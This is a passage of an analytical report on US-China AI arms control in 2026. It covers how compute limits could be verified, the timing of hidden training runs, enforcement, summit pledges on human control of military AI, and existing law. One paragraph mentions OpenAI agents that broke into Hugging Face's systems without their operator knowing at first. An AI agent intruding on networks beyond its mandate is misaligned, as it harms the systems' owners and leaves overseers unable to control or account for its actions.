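In mid-November the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed a declaration on AI supply chains, as VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported. They said they would work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technologies that could threaten national security. China's foreign ministry objected to closed, exclusive groupings. The arrangement may help the United States preserve its lead, but a cartel meant to prevent misunderstandings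 between the two rivals would need to include China.

### How inspectors could check a limit on training

Inspectors would begin by counting chips. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, so inspectors could record serial numbers at its factories and track each chip as it changes hands. They would need similar access to Chinese factories. Tracking would work much better for new chips than for the millions already sold. Epoch AI's lowest and highest estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China differ by enough to fill 13 secret data centres with 100,000 chips each.

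Inspectors would next visit data centres. A site with 100,000 H100s needs roughly 140 megawatts including cooling, about as much as 100,000 American homes, so satellite images and electricity records could help locate it. Once inside, inspectors would compare the chips' serial numbers with their register. They would also examine the network, because chips need very fast connections to train one large model together.

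Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips had been doing. The operator would declare how much computation it had used for customers, experiments and training, and the total should match what the chips could have performed. Secure logs on the chips could support the declaration, if engineers could make them hard for a government to falsify. The operator could also save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors could then repeat a short part of the training from one saved copy to check whether it led to the next.

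Small errors in a register of chips would matter. China has very roughly the equivalent of 2 million H100s, so a register that missed 5 percent of them would omit 100,000. Google alone has about 5 million, so missing just 2 percent of its chips would omit the same number. Inspectors would therefore have to be more precise in the United States, which has more chips.

### Example: the time needed for a forbidden training run

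Suppose a treaty bans training runs of 10²⁷ operations or more, and a country secretly attempts a run of that size. Each of its chips performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about what an H100 achieves at half its maximum speed. The run would take about 231 days with 100,000 chips and about 6.3 years with 10,000.

Inspectors have to detect the run well before it ends, because governments then need time to check the evidence, argue about it and act. If inspectors came every six months and the run began the day after a visit, they would discover it about 50 days before it ended. For comparison, the IAEA aims to detect within about a month any diversion of plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is ready for use in a weapon.

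More efficient algorithms shorten these times, because they let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. The table uses the two rates of improvement that Cunningham and colleagues mention, threefold and tenfold a year.

| When the run starts | Operations needed | With 100,000 chips | With 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁷ | 231 days | 6.3 years |
| In one year, threefold improvement | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 77 days | 2.1 years |
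| In two years, threefold improvement a year | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 26 days | 257 days |
| In one year, tenfold improvement | 10²⁶ | 23 days | 231 days |
| In two years, tenfold improvement a year | 10²⁵ | 2.3 days | 23 days |

Even at the slower rate, after one year the larger site could complete an entire run between visits six months apart. The smaller site is also more dangerous than the 6.3-year figure suggests, because its operators could wait for better algorithms. If they started in two years, they would finish about 2.7 years from now, long before a run that began today on the same chips.

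The legal limit would have to fall too. If it stayed at 10²⁷ operations, a permitted run in two years would achieve as much as a run nine times as large today, even at the slower rate of algorithmic improvement. If the limit fell as fast as algorithms improved, it would soon cover smaller data centres, and inspectors would have many more to watch. The rules would also need to count the computation used for distillation and for training after pretraining, or developers would shift more of their work to those methods.

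### Secret sites, dual use and enforcement

Iraq belonged to the NPT and accepted regular inspections, but hid much of its nuclear weapons programme until after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA's members later drew up a protocol that lets inspectors look beyond the sites a government has declared. An AI treaty would need to give inspectors such powers from the start, because a hidden data centre could finish its work in months.

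Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic about verification. They argue that an ASI project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not be integrated with a country's economy, and that verification has historically succeeded under those conditions. Vaynman and Volpe see almost the opposite conditions in AI generally.

Both could be right if ASI came from a separate crash programme like the Manhattan Project. But so far, the most capable models have come from companies that also sell AI to the public. If ASI grows out of commercial products, there will be no separate project for inspectors to find, and Katzke and Futerman's argument will be much weaker. A cap on the size of training runs would avoid part of the problem, because inspectors would not have to know what a run was for. But it would also block large civilian runs, so countries would give up more by accepting it.

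Enforcement is even harder. The UN Security Council was able to order Iraq to disarm, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions, and either could answer an attack with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman reply that in a trust dilemma, where each country would rather not race, verification would mainly reassure each side, and the punishment for cheating would be a return to racing. This could work if inspectors discovered the cheating early, but the threat would come too late if the cheater was about to get ASI.

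Rewards might help keep countries in a treaty. Karl Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues considers transparency and technology-sharing agreements as ways to make the status quo more attractive than attacking a rival's AI project. A treaty could include such agreements too. For example, China might value a guaranteed supply of American chips, but those chips would also make it easier for China to cheat.

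Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who also contributed to the collection, thinks unrestricted competition is more dangerous than imperfect rules. He argues that rivalry is already leading AI companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will worsen as systems become more capable. He calls for baseline standards, verification and incentives to comply. The editors suggest that Vaynman and Volpe's cartel could be a way to organise these measures.

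Brundage himself expects AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027, which leaves little time for a treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took about three years to negotiate and almost two more to enter into force. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might enable countries to make binding commitments, but governments would need an agreement on ASI before they could rely on AGI to enforce it.

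### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments have done much less than any of these proposals would require. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that their officials held a first dialogue on AI in September, during a round of trade negotiations. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, chaired the dialogue. Economic officials can link AI to tariffs or chips when they bargain, but other officials would have to restrain the armed forces.

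After the Washington summit, both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). CBS News reported that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

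Trump said after the same summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He estimated the US lead over China at a year or more, while Epoch AI finds an average of seven months. A president who believes the lead is longer has less reason to accept a cap.

By mid-November the incident channel was not yet operating, and senior officials were mostly contacting one another directly, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. The channel is meant to stop an accident from turning into a national security crisis. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, gives the example of AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. It is unclear how one government would convince the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

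Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, told the news agency AFP that much depends on what counts as an incident and who sits at each end of the line. It also depends on what those people know. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had instead entered a Chinese power company's network, an American official answering Beijing's call could have honestly given the wrong answer, because at first even OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible. The channel would work better if companies had to tell their governments about such incidents immediately.

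The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced more promises but few details. Trump told NBC that he and Xi wanted at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Yet at the Asia-Pacific summit that week he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two countries had not resolved their dispute over chips, as Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) notes. The United States had tightened its controls three days before the meeting.

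The most specific promise concerned military AI. The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI and that AI should not carry out "major military actions" autonomously. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* adds that Bessent did not expect this to affect the competition for AI supremacy.

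The statements released after the talks include no written text of this agreement, according to VOA. China's official account was also more general. The state news agency Xinhua said Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government has publicly explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

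Bessent's wording leaves unclear whether the promise covers every military decision or only major actions. A rule for every decision would be very hard to keep, because a ship's automatic gun may have to fire at an incoming missile before any sailor can react. "Involved" is also vague. At the pace of the Iran campaign, about 330 strikes a day, one officer approving them all in a 12-hour shift would have about two minutes for each, so the AI might in effect be choosing the targets even with a human involved.

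Washington and Beijing set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. Agreement on both would still leave each country free to train an ASI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to hold such talks. He called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

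### Which rules bind anyone

The law of war already applies to military AI. The Geneva Conventions and customary law protect civilians whether a person or a machine selects the target. Additional Protocol I, added to the conventions in 1977, also requires its members to check whether new weapons are lawful. China is a member, but the United States is not. None of these rules explicitly requires a human to approve each attack.

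Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. In 2019 they adopted 11 guiding principles, including one that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The principles are not legally binding. The talks work by consensus, so a single country can block a treaty. More than 50 states have endorsed a 2023 American-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI. That declaration is also voluntary, and China did not endorse it.

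In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This political statement was narrower than the promise Bessent described, but it did appear in the governments' published accounts. Neither country could enforce it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit, because automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

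The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 also has no legal force. By contrast, companies that break American export controls can face criminal penalties, and the EU can fine developers that break its AI Act. But the export controls restrict sales to foreigners, and the AI Act exempts military systems, so neither would stop the United States from building an ASI for its own armed forces.

A treaty that did so would need the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, and a later president might abandon it. In 2019 Trump withdrew the United States from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty after accusing Russia of violating it. The treaty had banned many of the missiles that could reach European cities, but European governments had no vote on the withdrawal.
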